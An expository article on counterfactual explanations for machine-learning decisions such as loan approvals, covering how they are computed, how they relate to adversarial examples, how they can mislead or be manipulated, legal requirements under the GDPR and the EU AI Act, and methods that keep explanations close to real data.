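# Adversarial and misleading counterfactual explanations in high-stakes machine learning

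## What counterfactual explanations are and who depends on them

A counterfactual explanation, or counterfactual, explains a machine learning model's decision by showing someone an altered version of the input that the model classifies differently. In everyday language, it is a statement of what would have had to be different for the decision to change. The standard example comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). A bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000 a year, and that it would have offered her one if her income had been £45,000.

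Counterfactual explanations are appealing largely because they don't require anyone to explain the model itself. Even the small neural network that Wachter and colleagues trained for a demonstration had 941 adjustable weights, and a list of them would not help an applicant. A counterfactual gives only one fact about the model's behaviour, which is that its answer would change for a specific different input.

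A counterfactual explanation describes the model, not the world. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a man who trusts a colleague because she is a Capricorn. "If she were not a Capricorn, he would not trust her" may be true of him, but it is not evidence for astrology. Similarly, a counterfactual can describe a credit model correctly even when the model is wrong about who repays loans.

### Classifiers, boundaries and a small lender

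A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as "approve" and "refuse". Each input is a list of numbers, called features. A person described by two features is a point on a plane, and each further feature adds a dimension. The classifier computes a score from the features and compares it with a threshold. The decision boundary is the set of points where the model's decision changes. It is a straight line or a flat surface when the model is a simple formula, but a neural network's boundary can bend and fold back on itself.

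Suppose a lender uses two features, *a* and *b*, such as rescaled income and savings, and approves an applicant when 3*a* + 4*b* − 10 is at least 0. An applicant at (0, 0) scores −10, so the lender refuses her. The decision boundary is the line 3*a* + 4*b* = 10, and every point on or beyond it is a valid counterfactual, meaning that the model does give it the promised decision. There are infinitely many such points, so whoever writes the explanation needs a rule for choosing one. The usual rule is to choose the point nearest the applicant.

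Which approved point is nearest depends on how distance is measured. In Euclidean (straight-line) distance, it is (1.2, 1.6), at distance 2. In Manhattan distance, which adds up the change in each feature, it is (0, 2.5), at distance 2.5. Manhattan distance counts a unit of *a* and a unit of *b* equally, but a unit of *b* adds 4 to the score and a unit of *a* adds only 3, so the shortest path changes only *b*. Neither point is the closest by the other measure: (1.2, 1.6) is at Manhattan distance 2.8, and (0, 2.5) is at Euclidean distance 2.5. One applicant facing one model can therefore receive two different pieces of correct advice, either to raise income and savings together or to leave income alone and save more.

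A person's recourse is the set of changes she would have to make to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one, and the cost of recourse is the effort those changes demand. That effort is hard to measure for a real person. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) uses an ad hoc distance in its place, "as is general practice".

### The objective

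Wachter and colleagues turned the search for a nearby counterfactual into a minimisation problem, and many later methods keep its form. Holding the model fixed, they look for the altered input *x′* that makes this quantity as small as possible:

λ · (f(*x′*) − *y′*)² + d(*x*, *x′*)

Here *x* is the person's actual input, f(*x′*) is the model's output for the altered input *x′*, and *y′* is the output the person wants. The first term is a penalty that grows with the square of the difference between f(*x′*) and *y′*. The second term, d, is the distance between *x* and *x′*, which keeps the suggested changes small. The number λ (lambda) sets how much the penalty counts relative to the distance. When λ is small, the best solution stays close to *x* even if the output misses the target. A larger λ favors getting closer to the target, even if that requires large changes to the input. In practice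 Wachter and colleagues solve for *x′*, raise λ, and repeat until the output is close enough to *y′*.

In the lender example, a counterfactual that comes "close enough" to the target score can still be refused. With a target score of 0 and Euclidean distance, λ = 0.1 puts the minimum 1.8 units from the applicant, where the score is −1. With λ = 1 it lies at 1.98 units and a score of −0.1, and with λ = 10 at 1.998 units and −0.01. As λ grows, the solution approaches the boundary from the refused side, but it doesn't reach the boundary for any finite λ. An applicant who did exactly what this explanation recommended would be narrowly refused again. The fix is simple, but whoever generates the explanation has to aim slightly past the boundary and then check the result against the model.

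### What the choice of distance does to the advice

Both of the lender's answers were sensible, but on real data a poorly chosen distance can produce nonsense, as Wachter and colleagues showed with a data set of law students. Their network predicted each student's first-year average from race, earlier grades and law school entrance exam score, and each counterfactual described changes that would give the student an average prediction. For a student with a grade-point average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, the counterfactual based on plain squared Euclidean distance recommended raising the exam score to 20.6 and the grade-point average to 8.4, on a scale that normally ends near 4. Grades span a much narrower range than exam scores, so this distance treated an impossible rise in grades as a small change.

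The model was the same in all three cases, but rescaling each feature by its spread in the data changed the student's counterfactual to a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1. The paper's preferred distance left the grade average at 2.7 and changed only the exam score, to 34.9.

That preferred distance is the Manhattan distance with each feature's change divided by the feature's median absolute deviation, the typical gap between people's values and the middle value. A change then counts as large only if it is large compared with how much people differ. The Manhattan form also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps explanations short. But the weighting can change the advice. Suppose the median absolute deviation among the lender's customers is 2 for *a* and 1 for *b*. Moving along *b* alone is still a distance of 2.5, while moving along *a* alone to (3.33, 0) is now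 a distance of about 1.67. The advice switches from savings to income solely because of a statistic about other customers.

The data coded race as 0 or 1, but the unconstrained search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0. Wachter and colleagues had to run the search twice, once with each permitted value, and keep the closer result. They present their weighted distance as a sensible first choice, to be refined for each subject and task, and suggest that several diverse counterfactuals may serve a person better than the single closest one. Whoever produces the explanation has to choose the distance, because the mathematics doesn't determine which one is right.

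### How methods search

Methods for finding counterfactuals fall into four families. Hill-climbing methods start with one candidate and improve it step by step, but they can stop at a local optimum, which is better than all nearby candidates but not the best overall. Exact solvers translate the model and the distance into logical or arithmetic constraints and return the provably nearest counterfactual. Searches through real cases return an actual record that the model approves, or a route to one through other records. Generative methods search for the counterfactual among the outputs of a second model that has learned to produce realistic data.

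Slack and colleagues class Wachter's algorithm as a hill-climbing method, along with DiCE, a widely used method that returns several diverse counterfactuals at once. A hill-climber and an exact solver reach the same point on the lender's straight boundary, but they may reach different points on a neural network. To deal with this, Wachter and colleagues ran the search from several random starting points, kept the best result, and offered the other local optima as alternative explanations. That is a reasonable use of them, but it also means that the starting point of a search can affect which explanation a person reads.

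A counterfactual can be close to the original input and still be unrealistic, so some methods add a term for closeness to the data manifold, the region of input space where realistic cases lie. Much the same search, run for a different purpose, produces adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, usually slightly, so that the model gets them wrong.

### Who reads them

Counterfactual explanations are usually meant for the person affected by a decision, such as a loan applicant. Wachter and colleagues write that an explanation should help her understand the decision, give her grounds to contest it, and tell her what to change. The second purpose is easy to overlook. If the bank's explanation cites an income of £30,000 but she earns £46,000, the error in her file gives her grounds to contest the decision, and she doesn't need to change anything about her life.

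Operators are the professionals, such as clinicians, loan officers and plant engineers, who use a model's output and explanation to decide what to do. In a second demonstration, Wachter and colleagues trained a network to estimate diabetes risk from eight measurements. For one woman, a counterfactual showed that her risk score would be 0.51 if her plasma glucose concentration were 158.3 and her two-hour serum insulin level were 160.5. A doctor could compare that with what she knows of the patient. Using it to choose a treatment would be harder to justify, because the method treats the measurements as independent. Wachter and colleagues accept that experts choosing an intervention may want counterfactuals from an accurate causal model.

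Auditors use counterfactuals to compare groups. They calculate how much each refused person would have to change to be approved, known as the cost of recourse, and average it within each group. Slack and colleagues call a model recourse fair when the two averages differ by no more than a chosen threshold. If the average is 3 units for refused women and 2 for refused men, the difference is 1, and an auditor with a threshold of 0.5 would fail the model.

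An auditor can also check single cases for evidence that race affected a prediction. Among the five law students in the published example, the final counterfactuals for both Black students included a change of race to white, which is direct evidence of such an effect. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't prove race had no effect, since it describes only some of the facts on which the decision depends.

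Developers also use counterfactual explanations to find bugs. Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Counterfactual Explanations of Machine Learning Predictions*, trained decision trees, models made of nested yes-or-no questions, on two credit data sets. Because a tree can be read directly, they could list every counterfactual for a given applicant. One applicant was refused a loan of 836, but the tree would have approved a request for 663 or less, or for any amount between 883 and 1,285. It is hard to justify refusing a loan while approving larger ones to the same applicant. Another explanation implied that an applicant would do better to have no savings account, or not to disclose it, than to report a modest balance.

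A developer reads that last sentence as a fault to fix. An applicant can read it as a tip.

### What can go wrong, and who makes it happen

The same explanation can therefore help one reader and be used against another. The threats differ mainly in who acts and what they control.

| Who acts | What they control | What goes wrong | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nothing; the method or the reader errs | Advice that is unrealistic, unstable or easy to misread | Affected people, operators |
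| Model owner | The model, its training and often the explanation method | Explanations that hide unequal treatment | Affected people, and auditors who certify the model |
| Data contributor | Some of the training records | A model whose explanations give costly or false advice | Affected people, and the model owner |
| Querying user | The inputs submitted, and how many | Gamed decisions, a copied model, leaked training records | The model owner, and people in the training data |

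The situation in the first row can arise without anyone intending to mislead. Sokol and Flach observe that a counterfactual holds for one data point, but people tend to generalise from it. They also note that a single case usually has several equally good counterfactuals, with no agreed way to choose among them. Slack and colleagues study the situation in the second row, where a model owner wants to favour one group and still pass an audit.

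Distorting an explanation seems harder for outsiders. *A View on Vulnerabilites*, by Pachl, Langer and colleagues, surveyed more than 70 publications, up to March 2024, on the security of explanation methods. Most of the attacks on explanations that it found assume the attacker knows the model's architecture, its weights and the explanation method, which suggests that the likely attackers are developers and malicious insiders. The survey found only a few studies of such attacks on counterfactuals; most of the work concerns methods that score how much each feature mattered. Copying a model or gaming its decisions can require much less knowledge, because a counterfactual gives the user a point at or near the decision boundary. Sokol and Flach note that a counterfactual from a decision tree reveals the exact value at which the tree splits.

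These works support the claim that such attacks are feasible, but they offer little evidence of how much of this has happened outside experiments, and they give no rate for attacks on working lenders or hospitals. Slack and colleagues trained their manipulated models on research data about loans and violent crime. Sokol and Flach based their warnings on two credit data sets and on showing their system to the public, students and other researchers. The most vivid cases in the survey by Pachl and colleagues are a tampered CT scan that misdirects a radiologist's biopsy and a fraud detector altered to make fraudulent payments look normal. Both describe what an attacker could do.

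### Why the law increases their use

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, contained no legally binding right to an explanation. They recommended that companies offer counterfactuals anyway, partly because a counterfactual discloses little of the model. The law has since moved towards counterfactual explanations.

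An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the court responsible for enforcing that finding asked the EU's Court of Justice what the firm had to do in practice. The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Giving her the algorithm is not enough, but it could be appropriate to tell her to what extent a variation in her data would have led to a different result.

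That last suggestion describes a counterfactual explanation without using the term. The wording is only "could in particular be appropriate", so a company may be able to comply by other means, but a company looking for a safe format now has one that the court has approved. The following month, the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers about the judgment.

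The Court of Justice ruled that a company that believes an explanation would expose its trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law may not exclude access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. Companies therefore cannot decide the matter themselves by claiming secrecy, which makes it more important to know how much a counterfactual reveals.

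The EU's AI Act adds a second right. Article 86, which Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) reproduces from the Official Journal, covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and rest on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. Credit scoring of individuals is on that list. A person who considers that such a decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision from the deployer, the organisation using the system. The article does not mention counterfactuals, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

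The Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, and Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended provision on dates, lists no exception for Article 86. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* likewise reads the 2026 amendments as leaving unchanged the date of any obligation they do not specifically address. On that reading, the Article 86 right is already in force. But the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027, and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. A lender could argue that no system is formally high-risk until then, so the right does not yet apply.

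Another clause in the amending law may weaken the right for longer. The Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules start only if their design changes significantly from then on, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. Read literally, this might let a private lender that keeps an old credit model unchanged stay outside Article 86 well after 2027. Until a court or regulator rules on this, the GDPR gives a refused applicant a stronger legal basis.

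In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a creditor that refuses an applicant to tell her the specific principal reasons. Saying that she fell short of the creditor's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Creditors usually choose up to four reasons from a standard list, such as "balances on bankcard or revolving accounts too high compared to credit limits".

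Such a notice gives the direction in which the applicant needs to move but not the distance, so it is less than a counterfactual. A creditor with a complex model still needs a way to identify its reasons, and the features that change in a nearby counterfactual are an obvious candidate. However, those features can depend on how distance is measured. The invented lender's principal reason for refusing the applicant is low savings under plain Manhattan distance, but low income when the same distance is weighted by how much customers differ on each feature.

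## Why a counterfactual can be an adversarial example

A lender who wants to explain a refusal and an attacker who wants to fool the lender's model can run the same search. Each wants a small change to a real input that flips the decision. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner published an attack, now a popular one, that minimises

c · ℓ(*x′*) + d(*x*, *x′*)

Here ℓ is a loss that falls to zero once the model puts *x′* in the class the attacker wants, and c corresponds to λ in the counterfactual objective, which has the same form. The penalties differ slightly because Wachter and colleagues penalise an output that misses the target on either side, whereas ℓ adds no penalty once the decision flips.

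For the invented lender, who approves when 3*a* + 4*b* − 10 is at least 0, the nearest approved point to the applicant at (0, 0) was (1.2, 1.6) in Euclidean distance. DeepFool, an attack that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published in 2016, follows the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest, just far enough to bring the score to 0. The gradient is (3, 4), its squared length is 25, and the score is 10 short, so DeepFool moves the applicant by 10/25 of (3, 4), which is (1.2, 1.6). With squared Euclidean distance and the loss that Carlini and Wagner recommend, their attack reaches the same point whenever c is at least 0.4. The lender could therefore send an applicant the same values as advice that an attacker would use to forge an application.

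### How close the searches come on real data

*Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) compares counterfactual methods with attacks beyond the easy case of a straight boundary. It pairs Wachter's method with Carlini and Wagner's attack and with DeepFool, and it pairs a counterfactual method called C-CHVAE with an attack called NAE (natural adversarial example). Both C-CHVAE and NAE use a generative model that compresses a record into a short code and can expand nearby codes into realistic records. They look for the closest code whose expanded record gets a different decision, which should keep their results near the data manifold.

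For each pair, Pawelczyk and colleagues proved an upper limit on the distance between the two results. The limits for Wachter's method assume that the model's score is linear, or that a linear approximation holds near the input. They tighten when the person's score is already close to the target and when the gradient is small. The limit for C-CHVAE and NAE assumes that the generative model stretches distances by at most a factor L. If the two methods find their answers at distances r₁ and r₂ from the original code, the expanded records are at most L(r₁ + r₂) apart. For example, if L = 2 and the search distances are 0.5 and 0.7, the records are at most 2.4 apart.

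None of the distances measured on three real data sets exceeded its proven limit. This is weak evidence that the methods agree, because the limits can be very loose. For example, if the invented lender's search gives equal weight to the squared error and the squared distance, Wachter's method stops about 0.08 units short of DeepFool's answer, while the limit for that pair is 48.

Direct comparisons are more informative. Pawelczyk and colleagues used three data sets: census data on 48,842 adults (Adult), to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000; records of 10,000 criminal defendants (COMPAS), to predict whether to grant bail; and 1,000 German credit applications. On each data set they trained a logistic regression, which has a flat decision boundary, and a small neural network. They then used each method to generate changes that would turn unfavourable predictions into favourable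 ones, and ranked the features by how the method had changed them. A rank correlation of 1 means two methods produced the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings were unrelated.

| Data set and model | Wachter's method and Carlini–Wagner | Wachter's method and DeepFool | C-CHVAE and NAE | Pairs with only one generative method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.57 to 0.68 |
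| COMPAS, neural network | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.65 to 0.71 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.80 to 0.86 |
| Adult, neural network | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| German Credit, logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 0.57 |
| German Credit, neural network | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.71 to 0.72 |

C-CHVAE and NAE agreed most closely in five of the six settings, partly because Pawelczyk and colleagues gave both methods the same generative model. They had already proved that this makes the two objectives identical if every feature can change. Judging by the last column, whether a method uses a generative model predicts its output better than whether its inventors meant it as an explanation or an attack.

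The experiment allowed every feature to change, including ones that no applicant could alter, so methods with realistic constraints might agree less. Nobody checked whether the model was wrong about the altered records, so an "adversarial example" in these results is whatever an attack algorithm returned. Pawelczyk and colleagues end by asking whether decision makers who issue counterfactuals are tricking their own models. We can't tell from the correlations, because the answer depends on what makes an example adversarial.

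### What makes an example adversarial

Wachter and colleagues described an adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name", but they saw two differences. Attackers tend to use a different kind of distance, and they often produce inputs that could not occur in reality. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) reports that Browne and Swift rejected both differences in 2020. They argued that a badly chosen distance may make a counterfactual less relevant, but it is still a possible explanation. They also argued that attacks can work in the physical world, so their inputs are not always impossible.

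Browne and Swift concluded that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally the same and differ in what the changed features mean. A loan applicant can understand "€5,000 more salary" but would learn nothing from a list of changes to several hundred pixels. This is why the same search can produce usable advice from a loan form and apparent noise from a photograph.

Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples can't be told apart by whether the features they change are readable. Freiesleben imagines an applicant who gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has. Anyone can understand the number of pets as a feature, but the false claim still tricks the model. He also points to work by Ballet and colleagues, who used expert knowledge to find features that people consider irrelevant to a decision, and built attacks on tabular data by changing mainly those.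 Other researchers have produced apparently meaningful counterfactuals for images, even though the input features are individual pixels.

Freiesleben uses the true label, the answer a correct model would give, to distinguish adversarial examples from counterfactuals. He defines an adversarial example as an input within a chosen distance ε of the original that receives a different and incorrect decision from the model. A counterfactual is the closest input that receives a different decision, whether right or wrong.

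His argument for this uses an imaginary classifier of handwritten digits that never makes a mistake. Starting from a 3, one can search for the closest image that the classifier labels as something else and find, say, a 9 that looks a lot like the 3. This image is a counterfactual, but it really is a 9, so the classifier has labeled it correctly. An adversarial example has to be misclassified, so none exists for this classifier, and counterfactuals and adversarial examples therefore can't be the same thing.

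The definitions also differ in how close the new input must be to the original. An adversarial example only has to be close enough, and an attacker may prefer one further past the decision boundary because it is more likely to fool other models too. A counterfactual explanation should use the closest input that changes the decision, because any unnecessary change looks like a reason for the rejection. Suppose a €5,000 raise would be enough to get an applicant approved, but she receives a slightly more distant alternative that also changes her gender from female to male. She would conclude that being a woman had counted against her, even though the model ignores gender.

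Freiesleben's criterion seems right to me as a matter of what we care about, but "true label" is a demanding requirement.

A person can label an altered photograph by looking at it, but an altered loan record describes an applicant who doesn't exist, and nobody will ever observe whether she repays. Freiesleben accepts that only inputs with a true label can be adversarial in his sense, so people often can't apply his definition to a single lending or bail case.

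In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) generate counterfactuals while training a model and reuse the unfinished ones as adversarial examples. No expert labels these examples, so the criterion had to be one that a computer could apply. They chose imperceptibility over misclassification, and note that this departs from Freiesleben. An unfinished counterfactual qualifies if no single feature has changed by more than ε, and the training then pushes the model to keep the original label.

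This rule is easy to apply, but it assumes that a small change never alters the right answer, which is false for anyone just below a legitimate threshold. An unfinished counterfactual also may not have flipped the decision yet, so some of these adversarial examples don't fool the model. The rule makes sense for training a steadier model, but it is a poor way to decide whether an applicant got bad advice, because that requires indirect evidence about the true label.

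### When the nearest approval lies outside the data

The training data can provide some of that evidence. According to Freiesleben, counterfactual searches on images tend to return misclassified inputs because the training images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, and images of different classes lie far apart. The closest input with a different label is therefore likely to be unlike anything in the training data, and the model's answers on such inputs are unreliable. He expects less trouble for tabular data with few features, because models often extrapolate better there, the features depend on each other in simpler ways, and counterfactual methods usually change only a few of them.

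A counterfactual can be an adversarial example even when the model has only one feature. An invented model, for example, approves or rejects applicants on income alone. Every approved case in its training data has an income above £50,000, and the model approves incomes above that level. But it also approves incomes from £31,000 to £32,000, a range with no training data. For an applicant who earns £30,000, the nearest approved income is £31,000, so the counterfactual explanation is that she would be approved if she earned £1,000 more.

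The advice is valid, but no approved case in the data has an income near 31. The applicant would also probably misread it as meaning that 31 is the cut-off and that earning more can only help, yet the model would refuse her again if she raised her income to 35. Advice supported by the data would be to earn more than 50, an increase of over 20 instead of 1.

Laugel and colleagues (2019) call counterfactuals like this one "unjustified". They define a counterfactual as justified if a chain of points connects it to a training case that the model classifies correctly. The model must give every point in the chain the same decision as the counterfactual, and no step between points may be longer than a chosen limit.

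Suppose the data include a correctly approved applicant with an income of 52, and the limit is 1. A chain from 31 can get as far as 32, but the next approved income is just above 50, more than 18 away. The chain cannot reach 52, so the advice to reach 31 is unjustified. A counterfactual of 51 is justified because it reaches the applicant at 52 in a single step.

With many features, nobody can find the gaps by eye, but a tester can sample points around the applicant, keep those that the model approves, and link any two that are within the step limit. The counterfactual passes if its group of linked points includes a correctly approved training case. A step limit of 20 would let the chain jump from 32 to 52, and the advice to reach 31 would pass. A very short limit with too few samples would miss chains that exist. Because the result depends on the step limit and the number of samples, any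 reported rate of unjustified counterfactuals needs to include both.

A counterfactual can fail the test even when the model is right. If people with an income of 31 would in fact repay, the model is right by luck, and 31 is a counterfactual but not an adversarial example in Freiesleben's sense. If they would default, 31 is both. A counterfactual can also pass when the model's boundary is in the wrong place, because the test detects only isolated pockets of approved incomes. Suppose the model approved every income above 31. A counterfactual of 31.5 would then pass because an unbroken run of approved incomes connects it to 52, even though every approved person in the data earns more than 50.

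Researchers also disagree about why models make such errors, and this affects how to interpret a strange counterfactual. In Freiesleben's summary, Szegedy and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to regions where data are rare, while Goodfellow and colleagues attributed them to the largely linear behaviour of many models. Ilyas and colleagues argued that models learn patterns that really predict the label but that people don't use. If that is right, a counterfactual that looks like nonsense may accurately describe what the model has learned. Making the explanation look more sensible would then hide the problem, and the developer would have to change the model to fix it.

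### Explanations built from attacks

Some researchers now use attacks to build explanations. *ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) does this for graph neural networks, which classify each item in a network by combining its features with those of the items linked to it. A counterfactual for such a model can be a small set of links to add or remove. Explanation methods have mostly removed links, while attackers have mostly added them.

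Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a synthetic loan data set in which approval requires an income above 5 and more than three connections. Alice has an income of 6 but only three connections, so the model rejects her application. Removing connections can only take her further from approval, but a method that can add them may find that one more is enough.

A large network has too many possible additions to try them all, so ATEX-CF takes its candidates from GOttack, a 2025 attack that learns which positions in a network most influence the target's classification. For removals, ATEX-CF considers the existing links around the target. It then searches for a combination that flips the prediction with few edits, and penalises unnatural changes in how many links the items have and how tightly they cluster. Finally, it removes any edit that isn't needed to flip the prediction.

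On Cora, a network of 2,708 scientific papers and their citations, ATEX-CF flipped 72% of the predictions it targeted, using an average of 1.63 of the five edits allowed. GOttack alone flipped 53% and used all five edits each time. CF-GNNExplainer, which only removes links, flipped 49%. On an artificial network called TREE-CYCLES, ATEX-CF flipped 58% of predictions, while a rival explanation method flipped 74% but used more than twice as many edits.

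The best evidence that the borrowed attack helps comes from a variation of the Cora experiment in which Zhang and colleagues made adding a link use more of the budget. The method flipped 70% of predictions when additions and removals used equal amounts, but 42% when a single addition exceeded the whole budget and only removals were possible.

The paper's plausibility score uses the same penalties that ATEX-CF minimises, which gives ATEX-CF an advantage over methods that weren't designed to reduce them. The "misclassification rate" is how often the model's prediction changed, whether or not the new prediction was wrong. Counterfactual researchers would call this validity. As in the experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues, the results don't establish how many of the edited inputs were adversarial in Freiesleben's sense.

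The graph doesn't show whether Alice really formed the new connection or invented it, so the model receives the same input either way. If she formed it, she has followed the advice and meets the approval rule, but inventing it is an attack.

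## Keeping counterfactuals close to real data

To avoid advice that lies outside the data, many counterfactual methods search only among inputs that resemble real cases. They must estimate the data manifold from past records, so people whose cases are rare in those records tend to get worse advice.

### Density, neighbours and prototypes

The most direct approach is to estimate a density p, which is high where records are common and low where they are rare. A kernel density estimate, for example, puts a small hump over every record and adds up the humps. Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, state the search as finding the *x′* that minimises

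d(*x*, *x′*) subject to f(*x′*) = *y′* and p(*x′*) > γ

Here γ (gamma) is the lowest density that the search accepts.

In the income-pocket example, a density estimated only from approved records is almost zero in the stray pocket of approvals between £31,000 and £32,000. A suitable γ therefore excludes the pocket, and the advice to the applicant on £30,000 changes from earning £31,000 to earning more than £50,000. A density estimated from all records may not exclude it, because many refused applicants on about £30,000 can raise the estimated density at £31,000.

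Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, illustrate the same problem with house prices. A model values a house below £500,000, and adding bedrooms but no floor space pushes the estimate above that. The altered house is still close to houses in general, since only one feature has changed, but it is unlike the houses that really are worth more than £500,000, which also have more floor space.

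Their simplest remedy doesn't need a density. It finds a nearby record *r* that the model puts in another class and adds a penalty for being far from it:

θ · ‖*x′* − *r*‖²

Suppose *r* is an approved applicant on £52,000. If we ignore the method's other terms, the search minimises the squared change in income plus θ times the squared distance to 52, with income in thousands of pounds. When θ is 1, incomes of 32 and 50 tie, because each gives 2² + 20² = 404. If θ is smaller, the best approved income is in the pocket, and if θ is larger, it is above 50. The data don't determine θ, so whoever sets it decides which advice the applicant gets.

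If an encoder (a network that compresses each record into a short code) is available, Van Looveren and Klaise use a prototype instead of a single record. The prototype is the average code of the K records closest to the original among those that the model puts in the target class. The penalty becomes θ · ‖ENC(*x′*) − proto‖², where ENC is the encoder and proto is the prototype.

An older alternative penalises inputs that an autoencoder can't reproduce well. An autoencoder compresses a record and then reconstructs it, usually badly if the record is unusual. But the penalty doesn't measure which class a record resembles. On handwritten digits, a search with only this penalty turned a 5 into a supposed 3 that still looked mostly like a 5. Adding the prototype gave a more recognisable 6, although it changed more of the image.

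Prototypes also make the search faster. When a model returns only predictions, estimating the direction of each step takes 1,568 queries for a 28-by-28-pixel image. A prototype can supply the direction instead, so each step needs only one query to check whether the decision has flipped.

All of these penalties work badly for real people whose circumstances are unusual. Suppose 20 of a lender's 10,000 good borrowers work on fishing boats. They earn nothing for half the year but have large savings. A crew member who is refused a loan might need only slightly more savings to qualify, and those 20 records are evidence that people like her repay. If the lender sets γ to exclude the sparsest 1% of records, it may exclude all 20, and she would be told that she needs a steady salary. A prototype with K = 50 has a similar effect because it averages the 20 with at least 30 people who have ordinary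 jobs.

Van Looveren and Klaise also label the records with the model's own predictions. If their sample included someone on £31,500, the model would label that person as approved, and the penalty could move the advice back into the pocket around that income.

### Paths through real cases

A counterfactual may describe a realistic applicant but give the person no realistic way to become one. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, give the example of telling a low-skilled mortgage applicant to double his salary, which may be hard unless he first acquires new skills. Their method looks for a chain of real records that leads from the applicant to someone the model approves.

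FACE treats each training record as a point and links two records if they are no more than ε apart. In the version that uses a density estimate, the link between records *xᵢ* and *xⱼ* costs

−log p((*xᵢ* + *xⱼ*)/2) · ‖*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*‖

The method weights each link between two records by its length times a factor that is larger when few people resemble the midpoint between them. If the density at the midpoint is 0.5, a link of length 1 has a weight of about 0.69. If the density is 0.01, the weight is about 4.61, so a route six times as long through regions of density 0.5 would have a lower total weight. The user can delete links that require an impossible change, such as becoming younger. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds the route with the lowest total weight to any record that meets a minimum density and a minimum level of model confidence.

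For the applicant on £30,000, FACE could pass through the incomes of refused applicants between £32,000 and £50,000 and end at the approved applicant on £52,000. If there aren't enough people in between, it returns no counterfactual. On an artificial data set, Poyiadzi and colleagues started with strict settings that gave no counterfactual, relaxed them until they got one they considered good, and relaxed them further until they got a bad one. A user who keeps loosening the settings to get an answer may therefore lose the protection FACE was meant to provide.

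Every FACE counterfactual is a real record, which rules out invented combinations of features but also shows one customer's data to another. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation*, a 2022 paper that uses FACE for comparison, notes that the method's memory use grows with the square of the number of records, and therefore runs it on only a fraction of them. A 10% sample would leave about two of the lender's 20 fishing crew, which is probably too few to form a path.

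*Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) also looks for a path through regions where data is likely, but uses Bayesian networks to model how features depend on one another. The method sums the negative log-likelihood over small segments of the path, weighting each by its length. It still depends on a good estimate of the likelihood.

### Searching inside a generative model

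REVISE, the method that Joshi and colleagues propose, avoids checking each candidate against a density by considering only candidates that a generative model can produce. It usually relies on a variational autoencoder, which has an encoder that turns a record into a code *z* and a decoder G that turns a code back into a record. REVISE encodes the applicant's record and then changes the code step by step to reduce

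ℓ(f(G(*z*)), *y′*) + λ · d(*x*, G(*z*))

where ℓ measures how far the model's decision is from the wanted one. It stops when the decoded record gets the wanted decision.

*Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2019) introduced C-CHVAE, which measures closeness between a generative model's codes for records instead of between the records themselves. It also leaves a person's fixed features, such as age, unchanged and conditions the generative model on them. A 22-year-old without a degree should therefore get suggestions typical of people like her.

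The paper also measures how hard a suggestion is by how many percentile places a person must climb or drop on each feature. In its invented example, cutting credit card debt from $5,000 to $3,500 and raising savings from $200 to $600 moves the 22-year-old 40 places in total. Raising her monthly income from $2,500 to $10,000 and reducing her other loans from five to two moves her 75 places. On real data, the paper reports that staying close to the data made the suggestions harder to carry out. (It calls such counterfactuals "faithful", but it means faithful to the data and not to the model.)

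A poor generative model can produce impossible records. Joshi and colleagues tested REVISE on credit card customers whom a model expected to default. One customer's counterfactual had a most recent bill of about 2,060 but a highest bill over the last six months of about 1,549, which is a contradiction. It also reduced her most recent payment from 80 to 0, which is a strange way to look less likely to default. An earlier method by Ustun and colleagues, applied to a linear model, recommended raising that payment to 6,010. Joshi and colleagues suggest that searching among the original features, with explicit rules and a penalty for leaving the manifold, would remove the contradiction.

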